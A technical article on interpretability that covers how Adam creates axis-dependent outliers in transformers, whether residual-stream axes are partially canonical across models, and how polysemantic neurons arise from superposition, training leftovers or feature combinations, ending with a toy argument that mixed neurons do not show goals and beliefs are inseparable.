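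Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need special coordinates in its residual stream to perform well. The researchers tentatively attributed the special coordinates to Adam, the training algorithm, which was the strongest remaining influence that they knew of that depends on the axes, but they said another mechanism might also contribute.

### How Adam depends on the axes

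To train a network, one repeatedly computes the gradient, which tells how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, mᵢ for the gradient and vᵢ for its square. Leaving out some corrections, it changes the weight by

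−η · mᵢ / √vᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. This gives a weight with consistently small gradients about as large a step as one with consistently large gradients.

On Adam's first step, mᵢ/√vᵢ is 1 or −1, depending on the gradient's sign, or 0 if the gradient is 0. Suppose there are two weights and the gradient is (1, 0). Adam takes a step of length η along the first axis. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), both coordinates move by η, and the step has length 1.41η. Gradient descent would take a step of the same length in both cases.

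Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the squaring, because rotating before squaring each coordinate gives a different result from rotating afterward. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no such difference, so Adam handles those changes the same way gradient descent does.

Singh also tested this on pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two models stayed equivalent apart from tiny numerical differences. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56% of their size. When Singh replaced Adam's separate vᵢ for each weight with one shared value, the models no longer diverged. The test did not rotate the residual stream, but it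 shows that Adam can lead two equivalent models to different solutions.

The training error does not prevent this. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) point out in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* that if a rotation leaves a network's function unchanged, the error stays the same throughout the rotation. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction and does not push the weights back if they move. In small image classifiers with purely linear layers, such directions still made up 38% to 86% of the size of Adam's updates. This explains how Adam can shift a model's axes for reasons unrelated to its task, but it does not explain in detail why a few coordinates become very large.

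### Training with and without Adam

The most direct test is to train the same model with different algorithms. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with models based on GPT-2 in *From Attention to Activation*. Kurtosis was about 140 with Adam, about 70 with RMSProp, which keeps only the average of the squared gradients, and about 3 with SGD.

The SGD model also learned most slowly and had the largest prediction error, so it may have lacked outliers because it was a worse model. To address this, Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with fixed random matrices and keeps Adam's running averages in the rotated basis. Kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. They also changed the attention formula so that heads could ignore every token, but that change had not removed the outliers on its own.

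*S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing models, cites another comparison with the same outcome. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 in models trained with Adam and stayed much lower in models trained with SGD. The paper concludes that the extreme sizes are preventable side effects of the training algorithm. The algorithm may matter less in fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam with Muon, which Singh shows does respect rotations, and finds slightly lower kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks.

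These results make a strong case that Adam is the main cause of the outliers, but they don't rule out that Adam benefits from the native axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the whole weight space. Elhage and colleagues saw no such effect, but they rotated only the vectors that pass between the blocks and the residual stream. Adam can therefore benefit from the basis of the whole weight space even if a model doesn't need outliers in its residual stream.

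Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the text, and they suspect that these coordinates do not correspond to any meaningful feature of the input. Outliers therefore show that training affects the axes. Testing whether the axes also carry meaning requires a statistic that compares each coordinate with something outside the model.

### Comparing coordinates across models

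de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared coordinates with three kinds of target: the coordinates of other models, human brain activity and linguistic properties. They studied the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. (They call the individual coordinates "units" or "neurons", although these coordinates do not have nonlinearities of their own.) If a coordinate is arbitrary, it should match these targets no better than a random direction does.

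Their comparison of two models works as follows:

1. Both models process the same 627 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers average the activations over its tokens, so every coordinate ends up with a list of 627 numbers.
2. On 60% of the sentences, they pair each coordinate of the target model with the coordinate of the source model that correlates with it most strongly. A strong negative correlation counts as well as a positive one.
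3. On another 20% of the sentences, they compute the correlation within each pair, reversing the sign where necessary. The average is the matching score.
4. They apply a random rotation to the source model's activations and repeat the procedure.

Step 3 uses new sentences so that pairs that matched by luck do not inflate the score. Even so, random axes score well above zero because the procedure can choose the best match from hundreds of them.

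The average score was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 before rounding and was positive in all 12 comparisons. Two copies of Pythia-160M, a small open model, trained from different random seeds scored higher, at 0.30, but their score fell by about the same amount after rotation. The effect is consistent but very small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in a coordinate, so most matched coordinates have little in common, and most of that similarity remains after rotation.

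The native axes also did better than random axes when the target was a linguistic property. One test measured whether a coordinate distinguishes a sensible phrase ("caterpillars, and other insects") from a wrong one ("caterpillars, and other gems"). Others used grammatical errors, the endings of invented words, and people's ratings of how pleasant a word is or how strongly it relates to each of the senses. The average advantage ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for the sensory ratings. It appeared in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the test.

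The brain comparison used recordings from people who had read the same 627 sentences. In one experiment, the score was 0.065 in the native axes and 0.054 in random ones. In the other, it was 0.071 and 0.052. Low scores are expected because brain scans are noisy, but all 12 models scored higher in their native axes in both experiments.

### How far the native axes are from the best ones

Random axes give a lower reference point. To get an upper one, de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that made the match as good as possible, again scoring it on new data. The best rotation did far better than the native axes, both on the linguistic properties and in the comparisons between models. A single rotation for all 16 linguistic tasks reached average scores between 0.58 and 0.78. This is easier than it sounds, because the tasks involve only 23 separate properties and the models have hundreds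 of coordinates or more, so a rotation can turn 23 axes towards chosen directions and leave the rest wherever they fall. The result still shows that the models represent these properties much more clearly along some directions than along any of their native axes.

In the brain data, where the gap was smaller, the native axes were about a third of the way from random to best. With all the language-responsive parts of the brain included, the scores were:

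| Experiment | Random axes | Native axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

The researchers call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the natural axes for describing what the model represents. A partially canonical coordinate can still be mixed, because the score measures whether the coordinate carries more information about a property than a random direction would, not whether it responds to that property alone.

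They also found that information about linguistic properties was concentrated in fewer coordinates in the native axes than after random rotations. They trained a linear model to predict each property from all the coordinates and computed the kurtosis of its weights. The kurtosis was higher in the native axes for every network, which means that a few coordinates had unusually large weights. They suggest that this concentration might reduce interference between different computations, but they did not test that.

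### When the difference appears

The difference between native and random axes grows during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that had the same size but different random seeds, using five sizes and 29 training checkpoints. Before training, the average difference in matching score was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end, it was between 0.009 and 0.017, depending on the model's size. Most of the growth came after step 30,000 of 143,000, long after the models had learned much about language.

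If the architecture alone caused the difference, the difference should have been there from the start. The researchers suggest that Adam may again be partly responsible. Each residual-stream coordinate receives contributions from many MLP neurons, and Adam adjusts each contribution separately. A coordinate that comes to depend mainly on a few neurons will respond to much the same things as they do. MLP neurons have privileged axes, and separately trained models can develop similar neurons, so some of that similarity could carry over to the residual stream. Nobody has yet shown that this happens.

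### Are separately trained models just rotated copies?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. McCann took nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m and, for pairs of them, computed the rotation R that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. McCann reports that these rotations are indistinguishable from ones chosen uniformly at random.

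The models share a great deal once one corrects for the rotation. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, on one copy of Pythia. When applied directly to another copy, the autoencoder did worse at most layers than always guessing the average activation. After McCann rotated the second copy's activations to match the first's, the autoencoder recovered between 85% and 99% of their variation. Individual features matched less closely, with an average correlation between models of only 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation, so the models are not exact rotated copies of each other.

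The evidence that R is random needs some care. McCann measures how far R is from the identity matrix I, which would mean that the two models use the same axes in the same order. The squared distance is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 · trace(R)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. For a random rotation the trace is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32.00. The measured average was 31.99. But suppose that both models had exactly the same axes and merely numbered them differently. R would then be a random reordering, which on average leaves one coordinate in its old place, so the trace would be about 1 and the distance about 31.97. The test can hardly tell a random rotation from a reordering, although the two have opposite implications for whether coordinates carry meaning.

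McCann also compares the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns different parts of the space, with those of random rotations. They match almost perfectly, but this doesn't rule out a reordering of the axes, because a large random reordering also has eigenvalues spread nearly evenly over all angles. The distance from R to the nearest reordering is more informative. It would be 0 if the models had the same axes in a different order, but it was 29.6. This corresponds to an average overlap of only about 0.14 between paired axes under the best possible pairing, where 1 would mean that they coincide. Some overlap is inevitable because the pairing picks out the largest entries of R, and McCann attributes all of the overlap to this effect.

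McCann's results therefore rule out separately trained models sharing most of their residual-stream axes, but not a weak tendency like the one de Varda and colleagues found. If five more of the 512 axes coincided exactly, the distance would fall only from 29.6 to about 29.5. The matching score is better suited to detecting a small effect because it adds up slight advantages across many coordinates and compares them directly with random axes. Both studies included the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which was one of the five sizes that de Varda and colleagues followed through training.

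The two sets of measurements are compatible. Separately trained models have largely unrelated axes, as Oskin found in small models, so a description of coordinate 300 in one model would be almost useless for another. But a small part of what the axes represent recurs across models, so McCann's description of the bases as uniformly random is too strong if taken literally.

It might not even stay accurate within a single training run. McCann compared one copy of Pythia-70m at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found a distance of 16.81 from the identity at one middle layer. By the formula above, the average coordinate kept an overlap of about 0.72 with its earlier self. This is a single comparison in a small model, and McCann notes that nobody has repeated the analysis on models with ten billion parameters or more.

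### Neurons and MLP outputs

An MLP's neurons form a privileged basis and its output does not, so the neurons should be more useful for explaining behaviour. Arora and colleagues compared the two in a study of subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B.

Their measure of behaviour is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb. They estimate each coordinate's contribution to this difference, keep the coordinates with the largest contributions as a circuit, and fix all the others at their average values. They then compute

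faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is the average difference in scores and "nothing" means that every coordinate is at its average value. Suppose that the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing active and 3.8 with only the circuit active. The faithfulness is then 0.95. They also do the reverse and fix the circuit while leaving everything else active. A good circuit scores near 1 on the first test and near 0 on the second. They chose the circuits on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new ones.

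Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates, even though the output is a fixed matrix times the neurons' activations (Llama's MLPs have no bias terms). The rest of the model receives only this output from the MLP. The matrix spreads each neuron's contribution over many output coordinates, so a mechanism that involves a few neurons can appear to involve thousands of coordinates. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would greatly overestimate how mixed the model's mechanisms are.

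Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons give smaller circuits because they are a privileged basis. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, since the hidden layer is also 3.5 times as wide as the output. Comparing the neurons with a random rotation of the same activations would be a cleaner test.

The size of a circuit also depends on how one estimates contributions. With integrated gradients, a common method, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The gap closed with RelP, which estimates contributions by replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, and about 200 neurons were enough. The resulting circuits were still tested on the original model. The larger count under integrated gradients was therefore partly a result of choosing the wrong neurons. These results cover one narrow grammatical skill, so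 we can't infer from them how many neurons other behaviours need.

### Directions that are privileged by their role

Some directions in the residual stream are special because of how the rest of the model uses them, whether or not they align with a coordinate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses one such direction, which corresponds to the model's own prediction, as a reference for describing the rest of the space. A much larger study from Anthropic in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for directions that influence what a model might output later, even if it is not about to output it.

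For each layer, the researchers compute how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same token and all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix J, then multiply J by the unembedding matrix W_U to get one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. They call this method the Jacobian lens because a matrix of such effects is called a Jacobian.

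The definition does not depend on the axes. If we rotate the whole model by R, the matrix J becomes RJRᵀ and W_U becomes W_URᵀ, so their product becomes

(W_URᵀ)(RJRᵀ) = W_UJRᵀ

The directions therefore turn together with the activations, as the unembedding's read-out directions do. Like those, they are too numerous to form a basis.

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next MLP amplifies these directions about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplifies the output directions of individual neurons hardly more than random ones. The researchers also found attention heads that pass information along these directions from one token position to another. As a control, they randomly rotated the whole set of directions without changing the model, and found no comparably distinctive group of heads for the rotated set. The rotation preserves the angles between the directions,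 so the original directions are special because of how the weights use them, not how they are arranged relative to one another.

Changing an activation along these directions changes the model's answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8 without writing "spider". When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with an equally strong one for "ant", the model answered 6.

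Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any one time, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into the part along a few of these directions and the remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another by swapping one part or the other, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the first part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%. A search for the largest coordinates or the directions with the most variance could easily have missed the part that most affected the answer.

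## What to conclude when one neuron responds to several things

The axes of an MLP's hidden layer are privileged, so an arbitrary choice of coordinates can't explain why a neuron there responds to both Korean text and citations, though it could in the residual stream. The network may have spread a few features over many neurons or packed in more features than it has neurons. The mixed response may also be left over from the network's random starting weights, or the neuron may detect a combination of the two inputs. These causes have different implications for whether Korean and citations are still distinct features inside the network.

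### Mixing is an observation, superposition is a hypothesis

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to several things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity. Superposition is one explanation for it, in which features correspond to directions and there are more features than dimensions. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some mixed neurons, but finding mixed neurons does not show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

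Suppose a layer with 10,000 neurons represents only ten features, along perpendicular directions that each involve every neuron. Every neuron is mixed, but a rotation would give each feature its own axis. If the layer represents a million features, no rotation can do this because there are only 10,000 axes. A method that separates the ten features may therefore fail completely when there are a million.

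*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder, a procedure that estimates the features from the activation, can still recover all of them accurately. The ten features above are not in superposition because their directions don't overlap, even though every neuron is mixed.

### The toy model

To study superposition where the true features are known, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input x is a list of n numbers, each the strength of one feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is less than n, and tries to reconstruct it:

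h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction along which h represents feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features. For a single feature, the reconstruction is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference, which other features add to the reading because their directions overlap with Wᵢ.

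When features are usually present, the network gives the m most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. When they are rare, it represents more than m of them. A network without the ReLU never represents more than m, however rare the features are.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through the case of two features and one dimension, which shows why rarity matters. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the network stores only the first and always guesses 0 for the second, its expected squared error is p. It could instead store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. A linear probe on h could explain at most half the variance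 in either feature, so a poor probe result does not show that a feature is absent.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the trained network arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and there is no bias, the network reads the features as follows:

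| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes all the negative interference. The trained network also learned a slightly negative bias, which reduces the false readings of 0.31. The bias reduces the real signal too, so the network learned longer directions to compensate. But when features 1 and 3 are present together, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. Such errors are rare because two or more features occur together in only about 2% of inputs.

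*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a more precise condition from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which analyses a related model with independent features. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if the kurtosis of their strengths is above 3, as it is for features that are usually absent and occasionally strong. If the kurtosis is below 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

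The hidden space in all of these models, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis, so these networks have superposition but no neurons in the strict sense.

### When the hidden layer has its own ReLU

Elhage and colleagues then changed the first equation to h = ReLU(Wx), which makes the hidden axes privileged. In networks with ten features and five neurons, features now lined up with neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became mixed, and some networks had both single-feature and mixed neurons.

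The hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task, and the networks tended to work around it. The researchers therefore also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. With 100 sufficiently rare features, the networks represented more features than they had neurons and still computed useful approximations. Neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one feature. Many others had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more. Such a neuron seems to respond to a single feature if researchers examine only the inputs that activate it most, so this common practice can understate mixing.

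Some mixed neurons also produced errors that another neuron corrected. A neuron might respond strongly to feature A and weakly to feature B, and its output weights would turn A into a large false signal for B. A second neuron would suppress B's output whenever A was present, and the final ReLU would remove what was left. The network as a whole therefore did not confuse A with B, though someone looking only at the mixed neuron would conclude that it did.

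Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results extend to real networks. They think the coexistence of clean and mixed neurons is likely to generalise, but they are much less certain about the pentagons and other shapes. They also point to some evidence from real models. For example, neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely mixed, as one would expect if they respond to very rare features.

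### How much interference a large network can tolerate

A high-dimensional space has far more room for nearly perpendicular directions than a two-dimensional one. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. For Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose k other features are active with strength 1 while the network reads one feature by projecting onto its direction. Each adds about 1/√d to the reading, with a random sign, so they partly cancel. The typical size of the total is

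noise ≈ √k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

With 64 other features active, the noise is 8/64 = 0.125. A feature of strength 1 reads as roughly 1 ± 0.125, and an absent one as 0 ± 0.125. If the layer represents a million features and a later layer treats any reading above 0.6 as "present", the later layer will wrongly detect about one absent feature per input and miss about one in 1,500 of the features that are present. The layer can therefore represent more than 200 features per dimension if few are active at once. With 1,024 active features, the noise is 0.5, and many readings will be wrong.

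These figures are averages. If all 64 small overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to 1, as much as the feature itself. It is therefore much harder to read every possible combination of active features with one fixed linear map, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the width required grows nearly as the square of the number of active features. Unequal strengths also make readings less accurate, since a feature of strength 10 adds about 0.16 to the reading of another.

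Training could choose directions that overlap less than random ones, but only slightly less on average. The survey gives a lower bound on the total overlap between directions. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this means the average squared cosine cannot be even 1% below that of random directions. But training can choose which features overlap. In the toy models, features that often occurred together got perpendicular directions where possible, while features that never occurred together were more likely to overlap. This arrangement reduces the noise in practice.

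Superposition causes other problems besides noise. In the toy models, vulnerability to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker can exploit the overlaps between features. Because of these overlaps, an edit along one feature's direction also slightly changes the readings of others.

### Mixing left over from training

Neurons can be mixed even when the network has enough of them to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity* explains how, using a network much like the toy model but with a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero. At the start of training, each feature happens to be connected more strongly to one neuron than to the others. The penalty shrinks the feature's weaker connections until that neuron usually represents the feature alone. If two features start out most strongly connected to the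 same neuron, that neuron can end up representing both.

With n features and m neurons, the chance that a given pair of features shares a favourite neuron is 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so we expect about n²/(2m) collisions. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five. In about half of them, the two features have opposite signs, so the output ReLU can keep them distinct and training does not push them onto different neurons. In the other half, at least one feature loses its connection to the neuron. A few mixed neurons therefore remain even with ten neurons per feature. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons is about the square of the number of features.

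The network saw only one feature at a time, and a commenter objected that training might separate the features if they sometimes appeared together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together, but agreed that the effect needs testing. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.), the published version of this work, adds that noise in the neurons can also make one neuron respond to several features.

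*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives further evidence that some mixing is avoidable. Starting training with negative biases made many more neurons respond to only one feature, without reducing performance, even when there were fewer neurons than features. In cases like these, the mixed features are distinct, and the network could have represented them on separate neurons.

### Neurons that detect a combination

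Sometimes a neuron responds to two things because the network needs to combine them. To multiply x by y, a network can use

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximate each square with several ReLU neurons. Each neuron then responds to a sum or a difference. Someone who varies x and y separately will find that every neuron responds to both, although there are only two variables and no shortage of neurons. Similarly, a neuron that tracks wind chill responds to temperature and to wind speed, and might look mixed to someone who has never heard of wind chill.

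Here, x and y are distinct before the layer, but the neuron combines them. If later layers receive only the product, they can't recover x or y. This is the only cause that could support a claim of inseparability, at least for the layers that depend on the combination.

A neuron may also respond to one simple thing the researcher overlooked. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) examined neurons that respond to "bank" in both its financial and river senses. They compared pairs of sentences that share a word but not its meaning with pairs that share a meaning but not the word. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were more similar when the sentences shared the word than when they shared the meaning. Many of these neurons detect the word itself, so it would be wrong to count them as combining two concepts.

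The network still distinguishes a word's meanings. In GPT-2, disabling neurons selective for one meaning harmed predictions mainly in sentences with that meaning. But shared words explain only part of the mixing. A deliberately conservative correction for word form reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard measure had flagged as mixed. Shared words also can't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean and citations.

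### Telling the causes apart

A list of what a neuron responds to cannot distinguish these causes. One needs to know the feature directions, compare training runs, or find out what later layers do with the neuron.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it | Are the features distinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary axis | A rotation changes which coordinates are mixed but not the output | The coordinate doesn't tell us |
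| Perpendicular features off the neuron axes | One rotation gives every feature its own axis | Yes, with no interference |
| Superposition | A decoder recovers more features than there are dimensions | Yes, with some interference |
| Leftover from training | The mixture changes with the random seed, and there are neurons to spare | Yes |
| Combination | Later layers use the combined quantity and not its parts | Before the layer, but perhaps not after it |

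Comparing networks trained from different seeds requires care, because superposition does not necessarily produce random mixtures. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share space, so different training runs could produce the same groupings. A neuron's mixed responses can also have more than one of these causes.

### Splitting neurons into parts

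Several methods try to break a mixed neuron into simpler parts. ROTATE, introduced by Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, uses only the model's weights. A neuron has one vector of output weights and, in a gated MLP, two vectors of input weights. ROTATE splits each as follows:

1. Multiply the neuron's weight vector w by the unembedding to get a score for each token.
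2. Search for a rotated version v of w whose scores have high kurtosis, meaning that v strongly affects only a few tokens. A penalty keeps v close to w.
3. Record v as one part, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel.
4. Hide the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and repeat, up to 50 times.

The choice of kurtosis is based on two other models, in which neurons that earlier work had found to promote a single concept had much higher kurtosis than random neurons from the same layers.

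One neuron in Gemma-2-2B has positive values on text about negation and comparison, such as code with minus signs, and negative values on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found an input part for words like "negative" and another for "until". It also found output parts that explain which words the neuron promotes at positive values and which it promotes at negative values.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each part of a neuron's input weights and wrote texts that should or should not activate the neuron. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of the descriptions predicted the neuron's response, compared with 33% to 49% for parts taken from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing one part greatly reduced the neuron's activation on texts matched to that part but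 barely changed it on other texts.

For the output weights, the researchers inserted the neuron's weight vector into a prompt and counted the words the model generated. Removing one part of the vector reduced the frequency of the words associated with that part by 87% to 90%, while removing a different part increased it by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation between cases.

These results show that the parts are useful descriptions, but it is less clear that the network itself uses them. Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, and ROTATE looks for sums whose terms each relate to a few tokens. It finds nearly the same parts from different random starts (an average cosine of 0.9), which shows that the search is stable but doesn't show that the network uses those parts. The researchers acknowledge that ROTATE misses functions unrelated to particular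 words, such as tracking position or regulating confidence.

There is also a limit to how separate the parts of a single neuron can be. The neuron adds up everything it reads into one activation, which scales its whole output vector, so all parts of its output rise and fall together. The network can promote one part without the others only if other neurons cancel the rest.

Liu and colleagues' *NeuronScope*, which starts from texts, finds groups of meanings for each neuron. Its explanations predicted activations with an average correlation of only 0.39 to 0.66, so these groups leave much of a neuron's behaviour unexplained.

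Sparse autoencoders can produce mixed features too. In two small models, Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the autoencoder features active on ambiguous words did not distinguish the words' meanings. In GPT-2, an autoencoder four times larger did no better. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that autoencoders mix features that often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated and coincide only because both are very common.

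A good score does not show that an autoencoder has found the right directions either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. The survey therefore treats being able to read a feature from an activation as a weaker claim than having found the right direction or knowing how the network uses it. Its highest standard requires an explanation to predict the results of interventions that were not used to construct it. For a mixed neuron, that would mean correctly predicting which of the model's answers change, and which stay the same, when one of the neuron's proposed parts is removed while the model processes ordinary text.

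## Why mixed neurons do not settle whether goals and knowledge are separable

Suppose a neuron responds both to what a system believes and to what it pursues. To see what follows, take an agent with only one belief and one goal. Let b be its belief about where an object is, with b = 1 for the right and b = −1 for the left. Let g be its goal, with g = 1 for approaching the object and g = −1 for avoiding it. The agent moves right if its action a is 1 and left if a is −1, and it follows the rule

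a = b × g

For example, an agent that believes the object is on the left (b = −1) and wants to avoid it (g = −1) moves right. This agent's goal and knowledge are separable by design. We can change either g or b without changing the other, and the agent will still use its belief to pursue its goal.

### Mixed coordinates can hold separate variables

The agent could keep b and g in a coordinate each. Suppose that it stores these two numbers instead:

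u = (b − g)/√2

v = (b + g)/√2

This rotates the point (b, g) by 45 degrees, and both coordinates are now mixed.

| Belief b | Goal g | u | v | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 (approach) | 0 | 1.41 | right |
| 1 (right) | −1 (avoid) | 1.41 | 0 | left |
| −1 (left) | 1 (approach) | −1.41 | 0 | left |
| −1 (left) | −1 (avoid) | 0 | −1.41 | right |

If the four cases are equally common, each coordinate correlates as strongly with the belief as with the goal (0.71, ignoring signs). Looking at one coordinate at a time, a researcher would find nothing that belongs to either. Yet both variables are exactly recoverable:

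b = (u + v)/√2

g = (v − u)/√2

They can also be edited separately. In the first row, the agent approaches an object on its right. Adding 1.41 to u and subtracting 1.41 from v gives the second row, where the agent moves left, away from an object that it still believes is on the right.

A common experiment would give the wrong impression here. Researchers often set a neuron's activation to zero and look at what stops working. If u is zero, both formulas reduce to v/√2, so

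estimate of b = estimate of g = (b + g)/2

Both estimates are correct when b and g are equal, and both are 0 when they differ, so the belief and the goal fail on the same inputs. Zeroing v makes both fail on the other half. The agent can still lose one without the other, because removing the activation's component along the goal's direction, (−1, 1)/√2, erases the goal and leaves the belief unchanged.

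Neuroscientists call this kind of mixing linear, because each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes three neurons whose activity depends on a stimulus and a context, each with two possible values. The four combinations form a flat rectangle in activation space. Replacing one of the pure neurons with a linearly mixed one tilts the rectangle but leaves it flat, so a later neuron that takes weighted sums can read the same information from it. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) distinguishes the geometry of a population's activity, which a rotation leaves unchanged, from its modularity, which is whether the neurons fall into groups with similar responses. A population can have a very orderly geometry without any such groups.

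The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They then compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks. In networks with tanh, which levels off at both ends, only 30% did. Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks have no modular structure.

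Saha and colleagues looked for two sets of coordinates that each support one task, then zeroed each set to see whether this impaired only that task. They used three kinds of coordinates: the neurons themselves, those given by a learned rotation, and those given by a learned invertible map, which can also stretch the space. Their score is higher when zeroing a set impairs its own task but not the other.

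| Coordinates | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks showed no separation when judged by their neurons. A search for a better way to divide the neurons raised the score only to 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear double dissociation, in which each of two interventions impairs one function and spares the other. In the softplus column, the invertible map that the search found scored slightly lower than the best rotation. Every rotation is an invertible map, so the search had missed a better one. A search that finds no separation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

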